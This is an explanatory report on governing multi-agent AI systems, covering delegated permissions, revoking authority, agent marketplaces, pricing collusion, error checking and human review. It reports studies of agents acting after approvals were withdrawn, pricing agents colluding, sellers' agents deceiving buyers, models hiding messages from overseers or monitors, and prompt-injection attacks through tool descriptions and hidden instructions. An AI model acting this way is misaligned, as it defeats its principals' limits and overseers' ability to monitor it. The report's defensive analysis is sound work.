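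Companies can use existing identity systems for much of this, and Reid and colleagues consider the underlying standards mature. Official guidance on applying them to agents is at an earlier stage. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and is still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to inform a draft project description. The main burden is administrative. Companies have to reassign agents when their owners change jobs, and they need software that can automatically issue and retire identities for agents that exist for only two minutes.

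### The confused deputy

An identity shows which agent is making a request, but the request may still exceed what the person behind it is allowed to do. In the confused deputy problem, an agent that has permission for an action performs it on behalf of someone who doesn't. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who cannot open the personnel database and asks an agent with access to it for everyone's salary. If the agent uses its own access to answer, the employee has got around the restriction. Ma and colleagues' specialist, which disclosed personnel records through another agent, was also a confused deputy.

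The problem is older than language models, but Reid and colleagues argue that these models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. A chain of agents makes the problem worse because the payment agent sees only the booking agent's request, not who started it.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are commonly used to build agents. All three could limit which tools an agent had, but none checked by default whether the values in a call, such as the amount or the destination account, were authorised. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out an instruction to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

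Mellafe Zuvic then put a checking program between the agent and its tools. It compared each call with a list of approved accounts and a spending ceiling that the model could not edit, and it blocked the same instruction. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that was told why each call was refused and tried to get around the check. An early version had a bug that let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because such a value is never greater than the ceiling. The rule therefore depends on careful programming as well as a good policy. It also reduces flexibility, because a legitimate new hotel would fail the check until someone added it to the list.

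### Authority that narrows at each step

The company can limit what a confused or hijacked agent can do by narrowing permissions every time one agent delegates to another. For the Sydney trip, the permissions might look like this:

| Agent | What it may do for this request | Spending limit | Further delegations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Arrange the contractor's travel | $2,000 | 2 |
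| Booking agent | Book flights and a hotel for the conference dates | $1,500 | 1 |
| Payment agent | Pay one airline for one ticket | $480 | 0 |

*DelegateGuard* (2026) expresses the rule as a set of comparisons between the new permission and the previous agent's. The new purpose must be the same or narrower, the data, operations and destinations must each be a subset of the previous ones, and the number of further delegations allowed must fall. If the booking agent tried to let the payment agent pay a second airline that the booking agent's own permission did not cover, software would reject the delegation before the payment agent received any work.

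The payment agent may be able to pay any supplier in the course of its other duties. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits an agent to the overlap between what its role allows and what the previous agent passed on. For this request, the payment agent can spend only $480 on one ticket, even if the card would work for other purchases. This limit also protects against the confused deputy problem, because the agent cannot use its own wider powers to carry out the request. Infrastructure outside the agents calculates the overlap, so a persuasive message cannot enlarge it.

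*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that authority cannot grow along a chain of delegations if trusted software verifies each one. The first agent's authority lies within the original grant, and each later agent's lies within that of the agent before it, so the last agent's must also lie within the original grant. In one implementation the paper describes, verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

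Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 when it inherited a general credential, and 1.5 on average when its permissions were narrowed. The simulation's design largely explains the gap, and both researchers work for a company that sells a product based on the same principles. The result shows that the mechanism can enforce narrow permissions, but the researchers did not measure how often those permissions would block legitimate work. They also found that three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, did not narrow permissions by default.

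Someone also has to decide what "narrower" means. Dollar limits are easy to compare, but it is less obvious whether permission for "a suitable hotel" is narrower than permission for "accommodation near the venue". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that the ordering depends on the domain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. The main drawback of narrowing is reduced flexibility. If the flight sells out and the only alternative costs $520, the payment agent has to go back up the delegation chain for approval.

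Permissions that are each narrow can also allow too much in combination. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) considers a task that allows one purchase. The purchase could be made twice if two agents each hold a valid permission to make it, or if one agent retries a payment that had already gone through. Ma and colleagues' service agents exceeded the cap on customer credit in the same way. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it, so that the other agents have nothing left to spend.

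### Checking again before acting

Permissions can also go out of date. The contractor's manager might approve the flight at nine and withdraw the approval at ten, while the booking agent is still comparing fares. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what agents do when their authority changes during a task. Five models worked on 18 tasks and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or one of its conditions changed partway through without notice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went ahead without authority in 30 of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25. In many cases the agent had no way of knowing about the change. But in 14 of the 36 runs it could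 have found the change by rereading the records, and Sonnet still went ahead in 9 of those.

When the system sent a notice, the figures fell to 0 for Sonnet and 1 for GPT. Giving agents a tool to check the status themselves was less reliable. GPT used the tool in 34 runs and acted without authority in 2, while Sonnet used it in 12 and acted without authority in 22. Weaker models often went ahead despite a notice.

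When the service that makes the change also checked authorisation, it blocked every unauthorised action and let every legitimate change through. The blocking was guaranteed, since the check applied the same rule that the study used to judge the results. The check has to be part of the action, because in Santos-Grueiro's other tests, systems that checked a moment earlier still acted on approvals withdrawn in between. It also has to test every condition against the same approval. For example, a manager might approve a $400 fare, approve the new price when it rises to $480, and then withdraw the second approval. A program that separately checks whether there is a live approval and whether the price is current could find both true, although nobody now approves a $480 ticket.

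The software check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. Asking a person to approve every step again would take far longer, and Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks and stricter ones where the stakes are high. That division is a judgement about risk, but it seems sensible to let software check that an approval is still valid and save people's attention for new or unusual commitments.

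### Withdrawing authority from work under way

If the manager cancels the whole trip, the company also has to stop work that the agents have already sent elsewhere. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a case in which the system confirms a cancellation and revokes the agent's credential, and the agent's program ends. But a queue has already accepted the agent's message, so a remote worker can still turn a reservation into a purchase.

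The proposed solution adds a barrier at the point where the purchase would take effect. In a small set of simulated runs, cancelling the task or cutting off authority at its source did not stop an already scheduled action, but adding the barrier did. The method returns "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, so that nobody mistakes a lack of evidence for a successful stop. It also does not block separately authorised work, since the payment agent may be handling other people's trips.

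Existing tools offer weaker guarantees. *Airlock* (2026) compares several and finds that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, attempts cancellation but does not guarantee it, and that OpenAI's Agents SDK does not stop synchronous tools that are already running. Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, so they need their own shutdown procedure.

What the company can still prevent depends on how far the work has gone. It can cancel a payment that the payment agent has not yet sent. If a booking request timed out, the company first has to find out whether the airline issued a ticket. If the booking agent has already sent the contractor's passport number to a hotel, changing permissions will not bring it back. Short-lived permissions reduce the exposure, but they may expire before a slow task finishes. Barriers also require the cooperation of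 every service involved, and a company can install them only in the systems it controls.

### When to use fewer agents

Many of these rules would be unnecessary if the company did not split the task between agents. Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider first whether a fixed workflow would do, with a language model handling individual steps in an order set by ordinary software. Travel booking suits this approach. The contractor fills in a web form, a program searches for fares within the travel policy, and a model helps only with requests that don't fit the form. A fixed workflow is easier to test and predict, but it works poorly for requests its designers didn't foresee. The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests asking whether a repetitive process needs to exist at all.

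A single agent keeps more flexibility and avoids handoffs, which can lose information. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Li and Wang in which the loss of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% when an orchestrator passed work to sub-agents. But a single agent has to see all the information for a task, including private facts that it might disclose. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini working alone disclosed private facts in 20 of 48 outputs, even though it could see the full restrictions. A stronger model with the whole transcript did so in only 1 of 48, so a company with access to a frontier model has less reason to split a task to protect privacy.

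Limiting permissions is a better reason to split work between agents. A single travel agent that reads incoming email and also holds the company card could make a fraudulent payment after reading one malicious message. A separate payment agent with a $480 limit would contain much of that damage. An ordinary payment program with the same limit would too, and it has no language model for an attacker to manipulate.

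## How can agents belonging to different organisations be governed?

A company's rules for its own agents do not bind a supplier's agent, which the company usually cannot inspect or stop. The supplier's agent may also cost the company money while working as intended, because the supplier gains from a higher price.

Suppose a café owner tells her agent to buy a refurbished espresso machine for up to $2,500. If the agent shops on a marketplace, the operator can set rules for every seller and suspend those who break them. If it finds a seller on the open web, nobody has that power, and her agent has to work out which of the seller's agent's claims it can verify.

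### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' objectives and whether the agents should cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. The report describes an experiment with two GPT-3.5 models. One had learned US driving conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other Indian conventions, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. A shared convention solves the problem, and no agent gains by breaking it.

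Conflict arises between agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome that could have been better for one side without being worse for another. If the café owner would pay up to $2,500 and the seller would accept as little as $2,200, a sale at any price in between is not a conflict, even if she pays more than she had to. But if both agents bluff until the talks collapse, that is a conflict, because both sides lose a deal they wanted.

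Shared resources produce conflict on a larger scale. In GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, groups of agents fish a lake, graze a common pasture or manage pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Newer models may do better, but Reid and colleagues point out that voluntary restraint is unstable, because a company whose agents hold back loses out to those whose agents don't. They recommend limits, such as quotas or prices, that a shared framework enforces on everyone.

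Agents collude when they cooperate in a way that harms a third party, in situations where they should be competing. Sellers' agents can collude openly, by discussing prices, or tacitly, if each learns that rivals will match a price cut. They might also hide messages in ordinary text. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

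Better models should reduce miscoordination, but Hammond and colleagues warn that such models could worsen conflict and collusion, since a more capable agent is better at pursuing its owner's interests at others' expense. Collusion is also hard to police from inside a company because the company profits from it.

### When agents set the prices

The best evidence from a real market involves software much simpler than today's agents. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Assad and colleagues found that margins rose where stations competed. Citing this study, Hammond and colleagues put the increase at 28% in markets with two stations, and Reid and colleagues put it at roughly 36% in markets with two or three.

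In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a simulated market. Agents built on a DeepSeek model sold the same product and were told to maximise profit. In each period they set prices simultaneously, then saw their own sales and, in most conditions, their rivals' past prices. A run ended once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Each condition had ten runs.

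With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. "Patient" agents were told to value future profits almost as much as present ones, while "short-sighted" agents were told to consider only the current period.

| Sellers | Average price | Reported increase over $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
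| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other doesn't | $1.58 | 7% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

In standard game theory, whether sellers keep prices high depends on how much they value future profit. Suppose each seller earns $10 per period at the high price and $6 under normal competition, and a seller that undercuts its rival earns $14 once before the rival retaliates by returning to normal competition permanently. Undercutting gains $4 now and loses $4 in every later period, so it is profitable only if the seller values a dollar of profit next period at less than 50 cents now. A seller that doesn't care about the future will always undercut. If a seller cannot see its rival's prices, it may not notice being undercut and so may not retaliate,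 which makes undercutting safer for the rival.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile because real companies differ in their goals and data. Their results for larger groups support this less than they appear to, because the reported price increases are all measured against the competitive price for two sellers. Under the paper's demand formula and default settings, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers and $1.31 with five. Three agents settled on $2.00, which is about 46% above the competitive price and the same as a single owner of all three products would charge. Five agents charged about 15% above the competitive price.

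Using different models did not help much either. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, although both came from the same family. Limiting access to competitors' data helped more, but a marketplace can hardly hide prices it shows to customers.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a first test of several remedies for collusion. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting the expected damages for collusion from the agents' payoffs brought prices close to that level, and adding a new seller lowered them further. The result shows that incentives work better than warnings, but it doesn't show how to apply them in a real marketplace, which would have to detect collusion before it could charge damages.

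### When agents buy and sell

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees. In December 2025, each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and received a $100 budget. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack for a week without asking them for approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned.

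In parallel runs that did not lead to real exchanges, Claude Opus 4.5 traded for some employees and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 for others. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to haggle hard made no significant difference.

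The employees with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, against 4.05 for deals by Opus. A marketplace operator who relied on complaints would therefore miss this kind of disadvantage, and would have to compare the prices that different agents get for similar goods to find it. The employees were colleagues trading small items through one company's models, so the gap could be wider or narrower between strangers.

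Buyers' agents may also be poor at shopping around. In tests for *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation of agent markets, they picked the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and the third almost never. Some models never waited for a second offer. Sellers would then compete on speed rather than on price or quality. A platform could counter this by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them in random order, though these experiments did not test that.

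### What a platform can require

A marketplace's strongest tool is the power to refuse entry. Before admitting a seller's agent, it can require the seller to prove its identity, accept standards of conduct and enter the agent in joint tests. Reid and colleagues argue that the admission agreement should also oblige companies to monitor their own agents for collusion and share the results, since no company would do this voluntarily. A test at admission is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after its owner changes its model, so the marketplace would need to repeat the test.

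Once agents are trading, each company holds only its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues propose a shared, tamper-evident log in which every company signs an account of what its agents did. As with signed handoffs, a signature does not prove that the account is true. If the café's record lists a 12-month warranty on the espresso machine and the seller's record lists six months, the signatures will not show which is correct. It is safer for both agents to confirm the same written terms before either commits.

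The marketplace's operator can also detect patterns that no participant can see. It can look for sellers that raise prices together and pause their trading. Matching price increases are better treated as grounds for an investigation than as proof of collusion, because costs can rise for every seller at once. The operator can also watch for buyers' agents that all switch to the cheapest supplier, push up its price and then switch to the next one. A short delay before each transaction would dampen that cycle.

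Deposits can discourage sellers from lying about quality. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which only the sellers knew how good their products were. Buyers saw the advertised quality and each seller's ratings. With ratings alone, sellers running on GPT-4o exploited the system's weaknesses. Deception fell in another version, where sellers could attach a deposit to a listing. A buyer who received worse goods than advertised could pay a fixed fee to challenge the sale, and collected the deposit if the challenge succeeded.

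The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating. A seller might save $600 by sending the café a poorly repaired machine instead of a properly refurbished one. If half of cheated buyers challenge successfully, the deposit must exceed $1,200 to make cheating unprofitable, leaving aside any harm to the seller's reputation. That is a lot of money for a small workshop to tie up in each sale. In the simulation, a challenge also always revealed the true quality, but in practice people can disagree about whether a machine counts as "refurbished".

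For such disagreements, Reid and colleagues recommend that the rules name an arbitrator, define what counts as evidence and set a period for cancelling large purchases. In their example, a company cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation for servers, but the agent relies on the old limit and closes the deal above the new one. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel before the seller ships anything, though it would also delay large purchases that nobody disputes.

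All these rules apply only on the platform. A seller's agent might send a link and suggest finishing the deal elsewhere. Reid and colleagues call this "substrate escape" and cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs. In it, hidden instructions got a personal agent to accept messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. The café owner can prevent this by giving her agent a fixed list of services it may connect to.

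### Protocols, identity and reputation on the open web

Outside a platform, agents still need a common way to communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents send each other messages and tasks. These protocols let two companies' agents exchange requests without custom software, but they do not establish what "refurbished" means, whether the seller is honest, or who refunds the café if the machine never arrives.

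Attacks can also come through a standard connection. Reid and colleagues cite tests on live MCP servers in which malicious tool descriptions were highly effective against agents. Publishers can sign their tools, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious one.

Identity needs a separate layer. Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself when it makes a web request. A verifiable credential goes further by providing a signed statement that other software can check, for example that the agent belongs to a registered business. According to Reid and colleagues, no widely trusted organisation issues such credentials to agents yet. Cancelling them is also difficult, because the issuer cannot contact everyone who might rely on one, and short-lived credentials do not suit agents that run for months.

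Payment networks have a partial solution. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf. This works because everyone involved already belongs to the same network.

Reputation systems depend on identity, because a seller with a bad record can otherwise return under a new name. It can also create dozens of identities that praise one another, which is known as a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. Owning many agents is not dishonest in itself, but a reputation system should count their ratings as one person's opinion, which requires identifying their owner.

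Even genuine ratings describe only past behaviour. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay which found that negative feedback rose 44% before sellers left the site, as some stopped caring about their reputation. An agent could build a good record on cheap items and then cheat on an expensive one, so ratings are more useful for small purchases than for large ones such as an espresso machine. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to overweight praise when they summarise reviews.

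### Buying from an unknown seller

The café owner's agent finds a machine for $2,400 on a website it has never used, and another agent replies to its enquiry. The table shows what the café owner's agent could check if the seller and the relevant services supported each method.

| Step | What the buyer's agent can verify | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | That the replies come from the website's own domain | Who runs the website |
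| Identity | That a trusted issuer linked the agent to a registered business | Whether the business is honest |
| Authority | That the business signed a statement allowing the agent to sell | Whether the business has since withdrawn it |
| Product | That a named repairer signed an inspection report for this serial number | Whether the seller will send that machine |
| Reputation | That ratings come from completed sales to different owners | Whether this sale will go the same way |
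| Terms | That both agents signed the same price, description and return period | Whether an arbitrator would read the description as she does |
| Payment | That an independent escrow service holds the money | Whether that service will handle a dispute fairly |
| Delivery | That the carrier delivered a parcel | Whether the machine works, until somebody tests it |

At present, the agent may get no further than the first row because, without a credential, it cannot tell an established repair shop from a website that went up yesterday. It could still buy the machine through an escrow service that releases the $2,400 only after the owner has received and tested the machine. Escrow is the most useful check because it works even if the seller is dishonest. The agent has to choose the service itself or use one from the owner's approved list, since a fraudulent seller could recommend a fake one.

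Suppose the seller's agent offers 10% off for an immediate bank transfer. The price is better and still within the owner's limit, so an agent that looks only for the lowest price might accept. A fixed rule that payments to new sellers must go through escrow would block the transfer. The owner can enforce that rule without anyone else's cooperation, just as she can require her own approval for any purchase above $1,000.

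The seller takes risks too. It needs to know that the café owner authorised the purchase and will not later blame her agent for a mistake. A signed payment mandate would help, and the escrow service can confirm that the money exists before the seller ships. Neither side needs to inspect the other's agent, and the results of an inspection would be unreliable anyway because an agent can behave differently in a test.

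### Who should set the rules?

One advantage of leaving governance to platforms is that they can act now, because a platform already has contracts with its members, sees all their transactions and can suspend an agent within seconds. It is also the only party that can both detect tacit collusion among its sellers and stop it. However, a platform that earns a commission on sales may tolerate higher prices, and it can use its rules to keep customers from leaving. Reid and colleagues note that members can write the framework themselves instead of accepting one from an operator. If those members are all sellers, they would also have a reason to tolerate high prices, so buyers and an outside arbitrator would need a say.

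Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, want to design the markets in which agents trade. They expect agents to form a vast, unplanned economy with few barriers between it and the human one, so a crash among agents could spread to the human economy before anyone reacted. They propose partly separate markets, possibly with their own currency and with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. In one example, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One gives way and receives payment in the agents' currency, which it can spend on something its user cares about more.

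But businesses want agents to buy real things, and each business that connects its agents directly to ordinary markets weakens the barrier for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that partial separation still limits the damage and that regulators could require sealed tests in high-risk sectors while leaving others open. Sealed tests seem reasonable for electricity trading or finance, where a crash would be costly, but are harder to justify for second-hand goods. A separate currency would also not help the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's experiment unless the market's rules compensated for the difference.

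A third approach is to build public infrastructure that any agent can use, such as identity registries and ways to report incidents. Hammond and colleagues call infrastructure for trust between agents an important open problem, and cite work on it by Chan and colleagues. The argument for public provision is that a company has little reason to issue identities to its competitors' agents, even though buyers would benefit if someone did. Public infrastructure would also help in open settings, where no platform's rules apply.

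Registration can work even if dishonest sellers don't register, because once most honest sellers have credentials, buyers' agents can refuse to deal with the rest or insist on escrow. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automated certificates for secure websites and became almost universal without the power to compel anyone to use it. But Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that an applicant controls a web address. Software can do the same for agents cheaply, whereas confirming who owns a business, or that 90 agents belong to one person, requires documents and raises privacy concerns.

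A registry linking agents to web addresses would be a sensible first step, since it would make known businesses harder to impersonate and could expand later. Buyers would still need escrow or a platform for expensive purchases from strangers. Platforms and competition authorities would still have to deal with collusion, because companies can collude under their real names.

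## How can errors be caught, contained and undone?

Some errors will get through even with structured handoffs and narrow permissions, so the insurer has to notice them, stop them from spreading and repair the damage. Errors are easiest to repair when they are caught early. If somebody questions the plumber's invoice before the payment goes out, the customer waits an extra day, but if the error is found after the payment, the insurer has to ask her for money back.

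### Checking handoffs and final results

The insurer could check the flood claim at the first handoff, by comparing the intake agent's summary with the invoice. It could also check at the end, by comparing the proposed payment with everything the customer sent in. Reid and colleagues recommend checks at both points, with fixed rules or a separate model to flag implausible intermediate results and a final check against the user's original task.

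The final check has to use the original request because the orchestrator's version of it may be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs to their causes. In one system, CaptainAgent, the orchestrator had given the group the wrong task in 20% of the failed runs. The other agents could then complete that task correctly and still not do what the user had asked for.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, compared the two kinds of check. In their pipeline, one agent extracted figures from company filings, a second calculated changes and ratios, a third wrote a report and a fourth reviewed it. Across 140 questions, the researchers planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output. A program then looked for these errors by comparing the agents' numbers with reference figures.

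| | No checks | Final check only | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality of the report (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

This comparison understates the value of the final check, which could flag an error but not correct it. A real company would hold a flagged report or send it back. In a separate test of how many errors a check could find, a similar program detected 92% of the planted errors straight after the first agent and 67% in the final version. GPT-4o, which had no reference figures, detected 72% and 51%. So a final check that can stop a report should be worth having, but it will miss errors that an earlier check would have caught.

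An example from Singh and Pawar shows why a later check misses more. The first agent gives a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next agent uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, who has no access to the filings, finds the reasoning sound.

The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the planted errors, and the two later checks raised the total only to 76.9% because they mostly found errors that the first had already caught. The 23.1% that got past all three is more than twice the 10.6% that Singh and Pawar predict by multiplying the checks' miss rates, a calculation that assumes each check misses errors independently of the others. The experiment planted every error at the start, so it cannot show where to look for mistakes that later agents introduce.

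The handoff checks raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions. The drop in quality came from the repairs. In 87 cases, the next agent removed the incorrect figure without adding the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar suggest giving that agent the correct value explicitly.

A more capable checker cannot fully make up for missing documents. Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the models that Singh and Pawar tested without reference figures, found 87% of the errors at the first stage. The models were better at spotting altered percentages than altered dollar amounts, many of which were still plausible, as the $4,200 plumber's bill was.

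### How often later agents correct errors

The insurer would need fewer separate checks if later agents reliably corrected earlier ones, but in Barrak's three-agent pipelines they reduced the number of errors by 23%. Across eight pipelines and three sets of questions, the planners gave 901 wrong answers, and 692 of the final answers were wrong, including new errors that the later agents introduced. The reduction was about 40% on the exam and programming questions and only 9% on the logic questions. The pipelines corrected about 60% of GPT-4o's mistakes on exam questions, but that was an unusually good result.

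Those pipelines also cost two to three times as much as simple single-model baselines, and the slower ones took 20 to 25 seconds per question instead of about two. On the logic questions, the extra money and time brought only a small improvement.

An earlier agent's wrong message can also cause a later agent to answer incorrectly. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave the receiving agent enough evidence to answer correctly and varied only the accompanying message. Wrong messages overrode up to 32% of the answers the agent would otherwise have got right. In 94% of the cases the researchers audited, the agent switched to the wrong answer in the message. Detecting and removing the wrong messages restored part of the lost accuracy.

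This suggests that a checking agent should see the evidence and form its own view before it sees the answer under review. Having the evidence available is not enough: in 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, another system in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained evidence against the error, but the agents did not use it.

### Voting only helps if the errors differ

The insurer could have three agents assess each claim and go with the majority. If each agent is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 72.9% of claims (0.9^3) and exactly two are right on another 24.3% (3 × 0.9^2 × 0.1), so the majority is right on 97.2%. If the agents always err together, the majority is right on only 90%, and the two extra agents add expense without improving accuracy.

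Real agents will usually fall in between. If half of each agent's errors are on claims that all three get wrong, and the other half are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. A vote can even be less accurate than a single agent. If errors always occur in pairs, so that two wrong agents outvote the one that is right, the majority is wrong on 15% of claims.

Using different models makes errors less alike, but models still share wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the corresponding figures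 were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. An insurer that chooses the three best models on the market may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

These percentages show that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, which can look like a consensus. They cannot go straight into the voting calculation, because they do not measure how often two models are wrong about the same question. Shared mistakes also affect agents that check other agents' work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

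*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote also gave weak models as much weight as strong ones, so shared errors may not explain the vote's whole shortfall.

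Voting is still useful for finding doubtful claims. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents give their first answers without seeing each other's, so that they don't just follow whichever came first. The insurer can then refer any claim the agents disagree on to a member of staff. It can also give the agents different evidence, such as the invoice to one and photographs of the damage to another. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, access to documents helped more than any change to the team's structure.

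### How many reviewers would it take?

People can catch errors that all the agents share, but people review slowly. If the insurer's agents take 2,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each action, every hour of agent activity creates 16.7 hours of review. The insurer would need 17 reviewers working without breaks, or 23 if each can concentrate for 45 minutes in every hour.

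With fewer reviewers, the queue grows or the reviews get shorter. Reid and colleagues warn that people under this pressure may over-trust the system's output and eventually lose the skills to judge it. This can happen long before a serious error gets through, so a lack of incidents is not good evidence that the reviews work.

One proposal is to set a maximum load for each human reviewer and track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agents. When the load exceeds the maximum, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add staff. Another suggestion is to reserve some decisions for people to make from scratch, to keep their skills up.

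#### Sorting by risk

The insurer can reduce the load by leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending only the rest to people. If it sends 5% of its 2,000 hourly actions to reviewers and allows three minutes for each instead of 30 seconds, it needs five people working without a break.

This approach can sort claims into the wrong group. The flood claim was for an ordinary kind of damage and under the $5,000 limit, so it would probably have gone into the low-risk group.

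The insurer can partly compensate by also reviewing a random sample of the low-risk actions. If 1% of the 1,900 low-risk actions each hour contain an error, a 2% sample (38 actions) has about a 32% chance of including at least one. Over an eight-hour day, the chance rises to 95%. That is enough to reveal a problem, but most of the errors will still get through.

#### Planted errors

Suppose the insurer tests its reviewers by adding 40 bad claims to the queue over a month, and they reject 26. Other reviewers then check the same 40 with no time pressure and reject 36. The gap of ten suggests that workload is the main problem, though reviewers may also need better training or more information to catch the four that everyone missed.

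Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for both invented errors and real past cases. The comparison measures only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include. A team that plants forged invoices will learn little about whether its reviewers would notice a genuine invoice that covers two jobs. The insurer must also make sure it never pays a planted claim that a reviewer approves.

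#### Reading what the agents write

A reviewer who wants to know why the agents approved a claim can read their messages and reasoning. Reid and colleagues recommend that every handoff include a short readable header with the objective, sender, receiver and delegated task, to make it easier to piece together an explanation from several agents' logs. They also suggest testing reviewers by asking them to reconstruct completed cases, and measuring how long they take and which handoffs they miss.

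An agent may also write out one plan and act on another, so its written reasoning is not always a faithful account of what it does. Reid and colleagues still consider reasoning traces one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, because the model uses the text to work through the problem and cannot solve some hard tasks without writing certain steps down.

Monitoring can make this evidence less reliable. If developers reward agents for messages that a monitor approves of, the agents may learn to hide the relevant information in innocent-looking text. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping the monitor's scores and the content of the messages out of any training signal. Software can also paraphrase messages before passing them on, which blocks many hidden signals but not all.

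### Should people watch the interactions instead?

In *Coordination transparency*, an article in *AI & Society*, Bohr argues that reviewing individual outputs is the wrong approach when the outcome emerges from coordination between machines. Governance frameworks designed for human decisions then create an illusion of control, because people have an interface but cannot effectively influence how the agents coordinate. Better interfaces would not help, because they would still be tools designed for human decisions, and coordination between machines works differently.

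Bohr proposes governing the interactions between agents directly by logging what they exchange, monitoring live how they coordinate, setting boundary conditions, and adding "intervention hooks" that let someone step in. This approach suits the case described by Ma and colleagues, in which service agents together gave customers more credit than the company allowed. A monitor that added up each customer's credits would have shown the total approaching the cap.

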